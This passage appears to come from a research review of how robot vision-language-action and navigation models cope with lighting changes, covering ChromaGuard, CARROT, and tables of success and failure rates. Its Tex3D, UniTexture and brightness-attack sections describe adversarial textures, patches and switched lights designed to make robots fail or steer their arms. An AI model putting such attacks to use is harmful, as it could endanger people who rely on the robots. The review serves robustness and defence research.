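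Pale objects are harder to identify because the spotlight changes their hue, turning the pink ball yellowish green. The Keio researchers tested red against pink in normal light and under the spotlight, with 40 trials in each condition. ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of trials in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight. It made 3 wrong choices in normal light and 11 under the spotlight, where they accounted for every failure. It still did much better than ordinary training, which scored 65.0% in normal light and 20.0% under the spotlight.

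The same arithmetic may explain a result in *RoboLight* (2026), where changing the colour of the light made some objects, such as a green cube, harder for a robot to locate than others. A green cube looks dark under light that contains little green. A purely green lamp would make the red and blue balls in the table look identical, and no amount of training would let a robot tell them apart by colour.

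### The camera's own corrections

Watanabe and colleagues left the cameras' automatic exposure and white balance on. White balance estimates the colour of the light and rescales the three colour channels to cancel it. In the example above, if the grey table fills most of the picture, the camera can multiply the red and blue values by 2.5. This restores the original colours of the table and all three balls, so the model doesn't have to handle the tint.

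A spotlight that covers only part of the scene is harder to correct, because the camera applies one set of multipliers to the whole image. The factor of 2.5 that corrects the area under the green lamp turns the area outside it magenta. White balance may have weakened the attack or spread its effects across the picture, but SmolVLA with ordinary training still failed all single-ball trials under the spotlight.

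Automatic exposure can hide a large change in brightness. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four models, including SmolVLA and π0.5, on the same type of arm in a lit room and again with 11.5 times less light. The models succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in the lit room and 19 of 40 in the dim one. But the images they received in the dim room were hardly darker, with average brightness down by only 3% for the front camera and 19% for the wrist camera.

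The colours also shifted, which the light meter did not detect. The lit room was about as bright as it had been during training, but the front camera's images there were warmer and 47% more saturated, while those from the dim room closely matched the training images. Cowling recommends locking the exposure at its training setting to test how well a model itself tolerates changes in light. ChromaGuard could be tested this way by repeating the two-ball task with exposure and white balance fixed. If its lead under the spotlight stayed the same, the lead could be attributed to the training.

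### π0.5 and the colour of the ball

Even with ChromaGuard, π0.5 did not reliably take the right ball. In normal light, its success rate was 51.3%, compared with 47.5% after ordinary training, a difference of three trials out of 80. Each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. Under the spotlight, ChromaGuard did far better than ordinary training (55.0% compared with 18.8%) but not clearly better than random recolouring (47.5%). In normal light, all three versions of π0.5 took the wrong ball about as often as the right one.

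ChromaGuard can only preserve an ability that the model already has, and π0.5 chose at random even without augmentation. The researchers suggest that its pre-training is the cause. But π0.5 usually told colours apart in the earlier tests with coloured blocks and cups, which makes this explanation doubtful.

Fine-tuning is therefore at least as likely a cause. π0.5 may have learned to go to either ball without using the instruction, and a robot that ignores the word "red" fails in the same way as one that can't see red. If a linear probe could read each ball's colour from π0.5's activations, the problem would lie in how the model connects the colour with the instruction.

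### Building brightness changes into the network

Augmentation can make a model more tolerant of changes in light but doesn't guarantee it. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead built this tolerance into the network's structure. Their November 2026 model, CARROT, is Diffusion Policy with only the vision encoder changed. Diffusion Policy is a robot model that uses camera images to turn random numbers into movements over many small steps.

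A network is equivariant to a change if that change in the input always rearranges the output in a known way. It is invariant if the output stays the same. CARROT is equivariant to changes in brightness through most of its encoder and invariant at the end.

It first makes eight copies of each image, with the lightness shifted by a different amount in each. To keep the values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), it places lightness on a circle that runs from black up to white and back down to black. If a pixel has lightness L, its value in copy i, for i from 0 to 7, is C(πL + 2πi/8), where angles wrap around after 2π and

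C(θ) = θ/π for θ up to π, and 2 − θ/π beyond it

A pixel with lightness 0.75 gives the values 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If the image darkens and the pixel's lightness drops to 0.5, the values are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which is the same list with its last value moved to the front.

The encoder's filters combine the copies according to how far apart they are on the circle, so darkening the image only shifts the results around the circle. The encoder then keeps the largest of the eight values at each location, which doesn't depend on their order, and converts the result into 32 points per camera that mark where the useful features are. The bright and darker images therefore give the same points and the same range of movements. Hue and saturation pass through the copying step unchanged, so the model can still learn to tell red from blue.

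The guarantee holds only when every pixel's lightness changes by the same multiple of 0.25 and none reaches black or white. Real dimming multiplies the light, which changes bright pixels more than dark ones. Halving the light lowers an ordinary image value of 0.8 by about 0.22 but a value of 0.2 by only 0.05. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether CARROT helps under a real lamp.

| Test | Diffusion Policy (%) | Diffusion Policy with Zero-DCE (%) | CARROT (%) |
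|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unaltered | 87.3 | 58.4 | 88.1 |
| LIBERO, lightness lowered by 0.25 | 44.3 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus lighting | 40.9 | 56.9 | 70.2 |
| Real arm, normal light | 87 | 10 | 87 |
| Real arm, dimmed light | 23 | 20 | 73 |

Zero-DCE, one of the enhancement programs from the DarkQA tests, improved results on dark simulated images but made them much worse on well-lit ones. CARROT did not reduce performance in normal light.

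The real-arm results come from 10 trials on each of three tasks: putting a cherry in a bowl, moving a red beanbag while leaving a blue one, and wiping off a red mark while leaving a green one. The last two depended on colour. In dimmed light, CARROT succeeded in 8 of 10 trials on the beanbag task and 7 of 10 on the wiping task, while Diffusion Policy succeeded in 3 and 2. The dimming was milder than DarkQA's mildest level. Average lightness fell by 27% on the outside camera and 35% on the wrist camera, leaving roughly half and two fifths of the light by DarkQA's conversion.

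Yang and colleagues locked the exposure and white balance, which probably explains why such mild dimming hurt performance so much. On Cowling's arm, with automatic settings, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 6 of 10 trials in normal light and 7 of 10 in light 11.5 times weaker. The contrast is large, although the robots and tasks differed and both experiments also changed the direction of the light.

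In dim light, Diffusion Policy usually moved towards the right object but failed to grip it, so its failures were mostly not about colour. A policy that used the scene's three-dimensional shape and no colour put the cherry in the bowl 9 times out of 10 in dim light. It succeeded only 4 and 3 times on the colour tasks, often cleanly grasping the wrong object. Ignoring colour, like random recolouring, made the policy more tolerant of changed light but worse at choosing the right object.

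Training on altered brightness can provide part of CARROT's benefit. On the Spatial suite under LIBERO-Plus lighting, Diffusion Policy scored 28.0%. Training it on all eight brightness copies raised the score to 57.1%, about two thirds of the way to CARROT's 71.7%. This improvement is consistent with ChromaGuard's success with a similar method, while the remaining gap suggests that CARROT's built-in structure adds something that training alone does not.

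CARROT does not model changes in the colour of the light, despite the word "color" in the paper's title. The general method could also place hue on a circle, but keeping only the largest value across hue-shifted copies would recreate the problem with random recolouring. On a grey table, a red ball and a blue ball of equal lightness and saturation would produce the same features, and the robot would again have to guess. LIBERO-Plus includes tinted light, but one variant can change several properties of the light at once, and CARROT's success rate was between 69% and 70% for all four categories of lighting change. Its score under a tint alone is therefore unknown. A spotlight like FLARE's would be harder still, because it changes colour as well as brightness and affects only part of the image.

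## Tex3D: object textures designed to make a robot fail

FLARE's spotlights tinted everything they lit, whereas *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the object a robot had to handle, altering its surface pattern but not its shape. With these patterns, four VLAs failed between 65% and 97% of their attempts at LIBERO tasks. Random noise on the same objects raised their failure rates by at most nine percentage points. A robot that tolerates random changes in an object's appearance may therefore still fail when someone designs the change to cause failure.

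### Altered furniture in 2020 and 2024

Before VLAs existed, researchers were already designing textures to make agents fail. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, attacked agents that move through a simulated house and then answer a question, such as what is next to the fruit bowl. The researchers worked out which views most influenced the answer and altered the textures of the objects in them. The accuracy of one agent, PACMAN, fell from 50% to 6% when it started 10 steps from its target and from 40% to 3% when it started 50 steps away. Accuracy stayed at about 10% or less when the researchers kept the same textures but asked a different question about the object or moved the starting point.

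On a separate set of 110 questions, PACMAN scored 22% with random noise on the objects and 6% with designed textures. Its usual score was between 40% and 50%, so random noise probably also lowered this early agent's score considerably.

In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) recoloured one large object, such as a sofa or a cabinet, on the route of HAMT, an agent that follows written directions through scanned buildings. A pattern designed to stop the agent did so in 76% of test cases, compared with 1% before. Sending it to a destination chosen by the attacker was harder. It ended up near that destination in 22% of cases, up from 4%, while its success in reaching the right place fell from 82% to 54%. The researchers don't report results for a random recolouring of the same strength, so it isn't clear how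 much of that fall depended on the pattern's design. Neither study included a physical test.

### A pattern that turns with the object

A flat adversarial patch works best from the view its designer planned for. If the camera moves or the object turns, the patch may slant, shrink or disappear behind the gripper, so the model no longer receives the pixels the attacker designed. A texture that wraps around an object turns with it and always has some part facing the camera. Chen and colleagues also designed each texture to work from several viewpoints.

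Tex3D compares its textures with the flat patches from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025). In simulation, the patches caused failure in every attempt under the original conditions, more often than Tex3D's textures did, but in only 67.4% of attempts after the camera angle changed and 63.4% after the object was turned. Tex3D's textures caused failure in 80.8% to 88.1% of attempts when the camera angle, the object's rotation or its position varied.

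### Getting a gradient from a second renderer

Designing such a texture efficiently requires a gradient, which measures how a slight change in each surface colour affects the robot's movement. The VLA provides the effect of each pixel on the movement, but the gradient also depends on how each surface colour affects the pixels. MuJoCo, the simulator LIBERO uses, draws the scene but does not calculate this. Changing one colour at a time and redrawing the scene would be slow, because a texture has thousands of colour values.

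Tex3D redraws the target object in Nvdiffrast, a renderer that, unlike MuJoCo, calculates how pixels depend on surface colours, and pastes the result into MuJoCo's image of the rest of the scene. Both renderers must use the same object position, camera and lighting. Without the matching geometry, OpenVLA's average failure rate fell from 88.1% to 65.8%. Pasting in objects with their original textures raised OpenVLA's failure rate by only 1.2 percentage points at most.

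Errors also matter more at some moments of a movement than at others. The model can correct a small drift while the arm approaches a bowl, but the same drift as the gripper closes may make the grasp fail. Tex3D estimates the importance of each moment from how quickly the camera images change. In one example, it gave the grasp a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement 0.20. Weighting all moments equally still produced an 82.1% failure rate, so most of the effect doesn't depend on these weights.

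### Results for four models

The table gives failure rates (100% minus the success rate). In the "any failure" column, the texture pushes the robot's movements as far as possible from normal. In the "chosen movement" column, it steers the arm towards a different target.

| Model | LIBERO suite | Unaltered (%) | Random noise (%) | Tex3D, any failure (%) | Tex3D, chosen movement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
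| OpenVLA | Spatial | 15.6 | 24.6 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 11.8 | 18.8 | 81.1 | 85.5 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 23.6 | 28.8 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 45.4 | 52.2 | 90.9 | 92.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 3.8 | 8.8 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 1.7 | 3.6 | 70.6 | 76.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 3.8 | 5.4 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 9.3 | 10.9 | 78.2 | 80.2 |
| π0 | Spatial | 3.5 | 11.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
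| π0 | Object | 2.3 | 8.6 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| π0 | Goal | 5.2 | 9.6 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| π0 | Long | 7.2 | 12.7 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 1.2 | 7.7 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| π0.5 | Object | 1.8 | 6.9 | 65.2 | 68.3 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 2.0 | 5.5 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| π0.5 | Long | 6.0 | 9.3 | 70.6 | 72.1 |

The highest failure rate was OpenVLA's 96.7% on the Spatial suite, up from 15.6% with unaltered objects. π0.5 failed least often, but still about 70% of the time. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 attempts at each, so any failure rate from a single run should be a multiple of 0.2%. Since 96.7% isn't, the figures probably average several runs.

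A failure in the last column doesn't prove that the arm made the attacker's movement. Chen and colleagues report that the robot's movements came close to the chosen ones, but don't say how close they would have been without the texture. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *UniTexture*. They designed textures to push the arm upwards, which worked on π0.5. But making a robot fail is evidently easier than controlling it, since on OpenVLA one such texture caused failure in 75% of attempts although it shifted the arm slightly downwards on average.

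### Random changes and chosen ones

Repainting objects plain green, red, yellow or blue did little harm. It raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 1.6 to 8.8 points, depending on the colour and the suite, and OpenVLA-OFT's by 0.8 to 5.1 points.

A simplified calculation shows why a chosen change can have a much larger effect than a random one. Suppose a texture has 3,000 colour values, and raising any of them by one step moves the robot's hand by 0.001 millimetres, some to the left and some to the right. Changing every value by ten steps in a random direction typically moves the hand about half a millimetre (0.01 × √3,000), because most of the effects cancel. If the attacker chooses the directions so that all the changes move the hand left, it moves 30 millimetres. Real models don't respond this evenly, but many small changes can add up in the same way.

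The designed textures can make a robot fail without being more conspicuous than the plain colours. Failure rates still rose substantially when Chen and colleagues limited the change in each colour value to 16 steps out of 255. By comparison, painting a black bowl bright red changes its red value by more than 200.

π0.5 usually succeeded even when masks covered part or all of its target, so the textures also don't work simply by hiding the object. Misleading patterns apparently disrupt the model far more than masking does.

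UniTexture provides a closer comparison of random and designed textures, with 100 attempts per condition and the same renderer throughout. Each designed texture had to work on all ten tasks in a suite, whereas Tex3D made a separate one for each task.

| Model | Suite and object | Original texture, failures (%) | Random noise, failures (%) | UniTexture, failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial, plate | 20 | 20 | 47 |
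| OpenVLA | Spatial, bowl | 23 | 47 | 75 |
| OpenVLA | Goal, plate | 23 | 33 | 42 |
| OpenVLA | Goal, bowl | 22 | 38 | 71 |
| π0.5 | Spatial, plate | 0 | 3 | 67 |
| π0.5 | Spatial, bowl | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| π0.5 | Goal, plate | 4 | 3 | 23 |
| π0.5 | Goal, bowl | 5 | 5 | 28 |

The contrast is clearest for π0.5, which was unaffected by the noise but failed most Spatial attempts with designed textures. OpenVLA was sensitive to both, and noise on the bowl alone doubled its failure rate on the Spatial suite.

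Random changes also do more harm when they cover more of the image. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) added noise to OpenVLA's whole camera image and found average failure rates between 48% and 85%, depending on the kind of noise. Each task was attempted only five times, but the result is consistent with the earlier finding that random spotlights made SmolVLA fail most of the time.

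The gap between random and designed patterns also appears when the pattern is flat rather than wrapped around an object. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a flat 25-centimetre square under the target object and designed its pattern to work in both of the robot's camera views. π0 succeeded 93% of the time without the square, 76% with a random pattern and about 25% with a designed one. The researchers had designed that pattern on another robot model, FastWAM, without using π0.

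### Textures designed on one model and used on another

Tex3D's textures also worked on models that were not used to design them, especially models closely related to the ones that were. Each range covers the four LIBERO suites.

| Designed on | Tested on | Failures with the texture (%) | Usual failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 61.5–70.6 | 1.7–9.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | 70.2–75.7 | 11.8–45.4 |
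| π0 | π0.5 | 49.2–58.4 | 1.2–6.0 |
| π0.5 | π0 | 55.8–63.7 | 2.3–7.2 |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 34.5–44.1 | 2.3–7.2 |
| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 27.8–36.5 | 1.2–6.0 |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 44.8–61.5 | 11.8–45.4 |
| π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | 37.2–48.4 | 1.7–9.3 |

Dai and colleagues found much less transfer from OpenVLA to π0.5. With the textures they designed against OpenVLA, π0.5 failed 3% to 8% of the time, about as often as with the original textures. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this, including the objects, the number of tasks each texture had to cover and the movement it was designed to cause. Testing both sets of textures on the same copies of the models would show whether the textures are responsible.

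Textures designed using π0.5 made OpenVLA fail 39% to 74% of the time. Some of these failures are due to OpenVLA's general sensitivity, since random noise alone made it fail 20% to 47% of the time.

### Printed objects on a real arm

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues 3D-printed plain objects and versions with the designed textures, and had a Franka Panda arm pick them up and put them down. The arm used a single colour camera, and they ran 100 trials of each task. To prepare the textures for real conditions, they had randomly varied the viewpoint, distance, brightness, contrast and blur while designing them.

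With the textured objects at various distances from their expected positions, the robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials. Flat patches caused failure in 40.8% to 50.8%, or 49.8% to 56.6% when they were designed with similar random variation. The paper's main text doesn't name the model that controlled the arm or give failure rates for the plain printed objects. The trials therefore show that the textures caused more failures than flat patches on a real robot, but not how many more failures occurred than with plain objects.

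### What an attacker would need

Tex3D requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one. The attacker also needs a 3D model of the object, a good estimate of the camera position and lighting, and a chance to swap the real object for a printed copy. For robots built on OpenVLA or π0, the weights are the easiest of these to get because both models are open. With UniTexture, the attacker has less need to know the task in advance, since one plate or bowl worked against ten different instructions.

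The evidence covers a narrow range of objects. Chen and colleagues' project page shows the attack on bowls, plates and groceries such as milk and tomato sauce, all rigid objects whose exact shape the simulator supplies. Cloth would be harder to attack because it folds. The models also learned from LIBERO's clean, uniform scenes, which the researchers suggest may be why they are so fragile. Models trained on many different mugs and bowls might resist the attack better, but the experiments don't test this.

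### Filters, retraining and removing the pattern

Chen and colleagues tried four simple filters on the camera image: JPEG compression, added noise, blurring and fewer brightness levels. The failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%. These filters mostly remove fine detail, and Tex3D's textures have little of it because the method sets colours only at the corners of the triangles that make up the object's surface and blends them in between.

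Training on designed textures helped the 2020 agents somewhat. Liu and colleagues retrained PACMAN this way and then designed new textures against the retrained version. Its accuracy was 23.6%, compared with 5.7% for the original agent and 8.5% for one trained on random noise.

The best evidence on retraining VLAs comes from work on flat patches. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenVLA-OFT's vision encoder on images with adversarial patches. They also added the changes learned on the Spatial and Object suites to models for the other two suites, without further training. The table gives success rates with patches in both camera views.

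| Suite | Defence | Original patches (%) | Patches redesigned against the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Goal | Retrained on this suite | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Goal | Changes from other suites | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| Long | None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Long | Retrained on this suite | 85.2 | 43.8 |
| Long | Changes from other suites | 79.4 | 46.6 |

A defence that looks nearly complete against old patches can lose half its benefit once the attacker adapts, as happened on the Long suite. It may also protect against only one kind of attack. After the same retraining, the original OpenVLA succeeded 60.4% of the time against the patches it had trained on, but only 2.8% of the time against another type. On a real arm with printed patches, the transferred defence raised the success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%.

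*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits the image and leaves the model unchanged. Its software looks for regions, other than the arm and gripper, that hold the model's attention, then tries several edits and keeps one that reduces the distraction. This raised OpenVLA's success rate under one patch attack from 0% to 52.9%.

This method would have more trouble with a texture on the target object, because the robot has to look at the object to grasp it. Covering the whole object with a mask might still work in LIBERO, given how well π0.5 coped with masks, but a robot that had to find the object in a new place would be unable to see it.

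## Household lighting and robots that navigate by instruction

An attacker using a texture like Tex3D's has to get a printed object into the room, whereas lamps are already there and people turn them on and off all day. In simulation, an ordinary drop in brightness cut one navigating robot's successes by more than half but barely affected others. Depth sensors probably explain part of that difference, but the robots also differed in their training. Lighting chosen to mislead the robots hurt performance much more, although repeated attempts may account for some of the effect.

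### Following a route and finding an object

In vision-and-language navigation, a robot receives a spoken or written route, such as "leave the bedroom, turn left and stop beside the sofa", and follows it through a building it may never have visited. In object-goal navigation, it receives only the name of an object and must search for it. At each step, a typical simulated robot moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 15 degrees or stops. An attempt, which researchers call an episode, succeeds only if the robot stops near the goal, often within three metres.

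The success rate ignores detours, so most studies also report success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · L_i* / max(L_i, L_i*)

N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L_i* is the length of the shortest route, and L_i is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that travels 15 metres to reach a goal when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.67 for that episode.

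Studies of attacks often report the attack success rate, which is the share of episodes that the robot completes in ordinary conditions but fails under attack. This rate leaves out episodes that change from failure to success.

### A dimmer ceiling light

In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated humanoid robot on 1,347 routes through buildings that were not in its training data. They set a ceiling light to 5,000 for daytime and 300 for night, and also tried a lamp on the robot. The table gives the success rates.

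| Model | Sensors | Ceiling light at 5,000 (%) | Ceiling light at 300 (%) | Lamp on the robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | Colour camera | 22.42 | 9.95 | 11.17 |
| CMA | Colour and depth cameras | 18.78 | 17.37 | 17.04 |
| RDP | Colour and depth cameras | 21.98 | 22.27 | 22.78 |

NaVid, a 7-billion-parameter model that chooses movements from video, succeeded less than half as often in dim light. A random baseline succeeded 3.04% of the time after travelling 11 centimetres on average, evidently because a few goals lie close to the start. Dim light cut NaVid's margin over this baseline to 36% of its original size.

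In the dark, NaVid had more trouble getting to the goal than stopping once it was there. The share of episodes in which it came close enough to the goal at any point fell from 27.32% to 12.47%. SPL divided by the success rate rose from 0.83 to 0.91, so the routes it took in its remaining successes were slightly more direct, probably because it could now complete only the easier ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to depth sensing. A depth camera measures the distance to each visible surface. A simulator can calculate those distances from the geometry of the scene, so dimming a lamp doesn't affect them. CMA and RDP therefore still received a perfect depth image when the colour image got darker.

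But the models differed in training as well as sensors. CMA and RDP were trained on data from this simulator, while NaVid was trained elsewhere and received no further training, so it may cope badly with any unfamiliar image. In a laboratory reconstructed with a different rendering technique, NaVid succeeded only 5.81% of the time and kept turning on the spot. The researchers suspect the cause was faint rendering noise that people don't notice.

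Depth also protected less completely in buildings from the training data, where dimming the ceiling light lowered RDP's success rate from 23.86% to 20.52% and NaVid's from 21.58% to 14.59%. Training CMA in the same simulator with and without its depth camera would show how much of its tolerance comes from the sensor.

### When the depth sensor fails

Many real depth cameras send out their own infrared light, so they can work in a dark room. Others compare two ordinary camera images and need visible light. Glass and shiny surfaces can cause errors in both kinds.

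In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested seven navigation models, three that follow routes and four that search for objects. They corrupted the models' colour and depth images separately. To imitate low light, they used a mask to darken each colour image unevenly, with or without simulated sensor noise.

VLFM searches for objects by building a map from depth and using a VLM to judge which unexplored area is most likely to contain the target. Its success changed by at most a couple of percentage points in low light. Models that use only colour images were affected more. With noise, success fell by about 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL, which also searches for objects. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are relative losses or percentage points.

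Disturbing the depth images reversed the picture. The table gives success rates where the paper's text states them.

| Model | Undisturbed (%) | Random depth noise (%) | Missing readings (%) | False echoes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 50 | 0 | – | 27 |
| L3MVN | 50 | 2 | 25 | 34 |
| WMNav | 55 | 49 | – | 47 |
| ETPNav | 56 | 53 | 37 | 53 |

VLFM was the most robust model when the colour images deteriorated, but it failed every time with noisy depth. Jiang and colleagues explain that wrong distances distort the map a robot uses to plan its path. A false wall in a doorway, for example, can block the only way out of a room. WMNav makes its decisions mostly from colour images and uses depth only to place things in space, which may be why its performance dropped less.

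The effect of depth errors depends on the kind of error and on how the model turns distances into a path, not only on how much the model relies on depth. ETPNav chooses its next waypoints from depth alone, yet random noise lowered its score by only three points. Missing readings harmed it more, and on a different set of routes, rounding the distances coarsely lowered its success rate from 65% to 48%.

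Darkness alone doesn't stop an infrared sensor from working, so these depth errors don't simulate night. A robot with such a sensor could perform well in a dark bedroom but badly beside a glass door at noon.

The researchers also tested two models on a real robot in a laboratory. With undisturbed images, both reached the goal in 25 steps. With dark, noisy colour images, the colour-only model Uni-NaVid failed, while ETPNav arrived after 50 steps. Training ETPNav on disturbed images reduced that to 42. The trial is only a demonstration because it has one step count per condition, but its results are consistent with those from simulation.

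### Three image encoders in five levels of light

Jiang and colleagues also credit VLFM's tolerance to its VLM, which was pretrained on a wide range of real images. VLFM has both a depth sensor and this pretraining, so its results can't separate their effects.

*LCLA* (Subedi, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of pretraining. The robot has only a colour camera and drives to an object that is visible from the start. The researchers first trained a controller that was given the exact positions of the goal and the obstacles. They then froze it and trained a small network to supply it with similar information from images and instructions. They could therefore swap the image encoder without changing the controller.

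The researchers compared CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, three encoders pretrained on images and text, in a simulated room that the robot had not trained in. The table gives success rates.

| Encoder | Very low light (%) | Low (%) | Default (%) | High (%) | Very high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.8 | 63.9 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | 64.6 | 71.3 | 77.1 | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| SigLIP2 | 70.9 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 81.4 |

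SigLIP2 did best in every light, and Subedi and colleagues conclude that stronger encoders are more robust. But from default to very low light, success fell by 8.7 percentage points for CLIP, 12.5 for SigLIP and 9.6 for SigLIP2. If each of the room's 12 targets had 30 attempts, each success rate has a standard error of two to three points, so these losses are too similar to rank. Better pretraining raised success in general but did not clearly reduce the harm from darkness.

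All three versions kept between 84% and 88% of their usual success in very low light, without a depth sensor. The training images may partly explain this, because the researchers had altered their colour and contrast and added blur and noise. The task was also easier than NaVid's, because a robot that has its target in view needs to recognise only one object, while a robot on a long route has to recognise a series of landmarks and can go wrong at each.

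### A brightness chosen to cause failure

In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could mislead a robot just by changing a room's brightness. They tested SPOC, which learned by imitating shortest routes, and FLaRe, a version of SPOC trained further with reinforcement learning. FLaRe is unrelated to FLARE, the spotlight search.

The robots had to find an object (ObjectNav), find and pick one up (Fetch), or visit every room (RoomVisit). The researchers compared the effect of setting a random brightness for each episode with that of using wall textures and brightness levels optimised by a search to cause failure. The table gives attack success rates, and all the brightness levels in it stayed constant within an episode.

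| Model | Task | Random brightness (%) | Optimised wall textures (%) | Optimised brightness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | ObjectNav | 23.23 | 54.90 | 60.38 |
| SPOC | Fetch | 75.00 | 87.50 | 100.00 |
| SPOC | RoomVisit | 23.75 | 50.62 | 52.44 |
| FLaRe | ObjectNav | 12.20 | 37.57 | 47.27 |
| FLaRe | Fetch | 17.27 | 53.98 | 68.81 |
| FLaRe | RoomVisit | 15.08 | 45.53 | 57.48 |

Optimised brightness did more harm than optimised textures in all six comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because light affects the whole scene, while the textures covered only the walls. The highest figures, for SPOC on Fetch, may come from very few episodes. The paper doesn't report how many of the 200 Fetch tasks SPOC completed in ordinary light, and a rate of exactly 87.50% could come from as few as eight completed tasks.

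Some of these failures might have happened without any change in the light. For SPOC on ObjectNav, the published percentages are consistent with 106 successes in ordinary light for the optimised attack but 99 for random brightness, out of the same 200 episodes. The ordinary-light runs therefore seem to have had different results each time, which is plausible because, according to the paper, the robot samples each action from the model's probabilities. Rerunning the episodes without changing the light would show how many successes become failures by chance.

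The search also gives the robot several opportunities to fail. It tries a slightly brighter and a slightly darker setting, moves towards the one that leads the robot further astray, and stops as soon as the robot fails. If SPOC fails 23.23% of its previously successful episodes in a single run under random light, at least one of three independent runs would fail in 55% of cases, and at least one of four in 65%. The optimised rate of 60.38% is between these two figures. Real runs aren't independent, because some episodes are easy every time, so reaching 60% would take more runs. Even so, a fair comparison would give random brightness as many attempts as the search had.

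An earlier experiment in the same paper supports this caution. The researchers ran SPOC on 200 ObjectNav episodes at brightness levels from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The success rate varied irregularly, and the best and worst levels differed by nearly ten percentage points. The researchers interpret this as a sign that SPOC is sensitive to moderate changes in light. But with 200 episodes and a success rate near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 points among 21 levels.

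Under random brightness, SPOC lost 23 of its 99 successes, or 11.5% of all 200 episodes. That is more than the gap in success rate between the best and worst brightness levels, so some episodes that had failed in ordinary light must have succeeded in the altered light. The attack success rate does not count these gains, so it overstates the fall in overall success.

### Switching the lights during an episode

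An attacker who controls a light switch can change the light at any step where this is likely to turn the robot further from its goal, rather than choosing one brightness for the whole episode. A sudden change may also make a familiar room look different from the images the robot has just stored.

Li and colleagues added switching to the optimised brightness. They also tested the same number of switches at random moments, and a single switch. The table again gives attack success rates. It leaves out SPOC on Fetch, where the rate had already reached 100%.

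| Model and task | No switching (%) | One chosen switch (%) | Many random switches (%) | Many chosen switches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, ObjectNav | 60.38 | 63.21 | 85.85 | 96.23 |
| SPOC, RoomVisit | 52.44 | 60.98 | 69.51 | 70.73 |
| FLaRe, ObjectNav | 47.27 | 48.48 | 47.88 | 52.73 |
| FLaRe, Fetch | 68.81 | 84.40 | 74.31 | 93.58 |
| FLaRe, RoomVisit | 57.48 | 68.50 | 70.08 | 74.80 |

Unlimited switching added between 5.46 and 35.85 points. SPOC's average ObjectNav episode also grew from 131 steps to 234.

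For SPOC, random switching produced most of the extra failures, so the flicker itself seems to be the main problem. Timing mattered more for FLaRe on Fetch, where a single chosen switch did more harm than many random ones. Elsewhere, one switch added 1 to 11 points. The smallest increases could come from the additional run alone, if the totals include episodes that had already failed under constant light.

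The attacker needs control of the lights, continuous knowledge of the robot's position and heading, and a way to find out how the robot would move under each light setting, but doesn't need the robot's internal weights. Those conditions are easy to meet in a simulator and much harder to meet in somebody's home. People in the room would also notice lights that kept switching on and off.

### Rendered lamps and scaled pixels

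The ceiling-light, encoder and attack studies changed lamps inside a simulator and re-rendered the scene. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, instead cut the brightness of finished images by about 80%. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *FlowDec*, tested NaVid with twelve kinds of synthetic image damage, including a darkening effect called "lightout". The table shows how much each change reduced success.

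| Model | How the scene became dark | Ordinary success (%) | Success in the dark (%) | Share of successes lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | Rendered ceiling light at 6% | 22.4 | 10.0 | 56 |
| SigLIP2 robot | Rendered lamps, very low | 80.5 | 70.9 | 12 |
| StreamVLN | Pixels scaled to about 20% | 56.9 | 52.6 | 8 |
| JanusVLN | Pixels scaled to about 20% | 60.5 | 56.5 | 7 |
| NaVid | "Lightout", shorter routes (R2R) | 41.4 | 29.8 | 28 |
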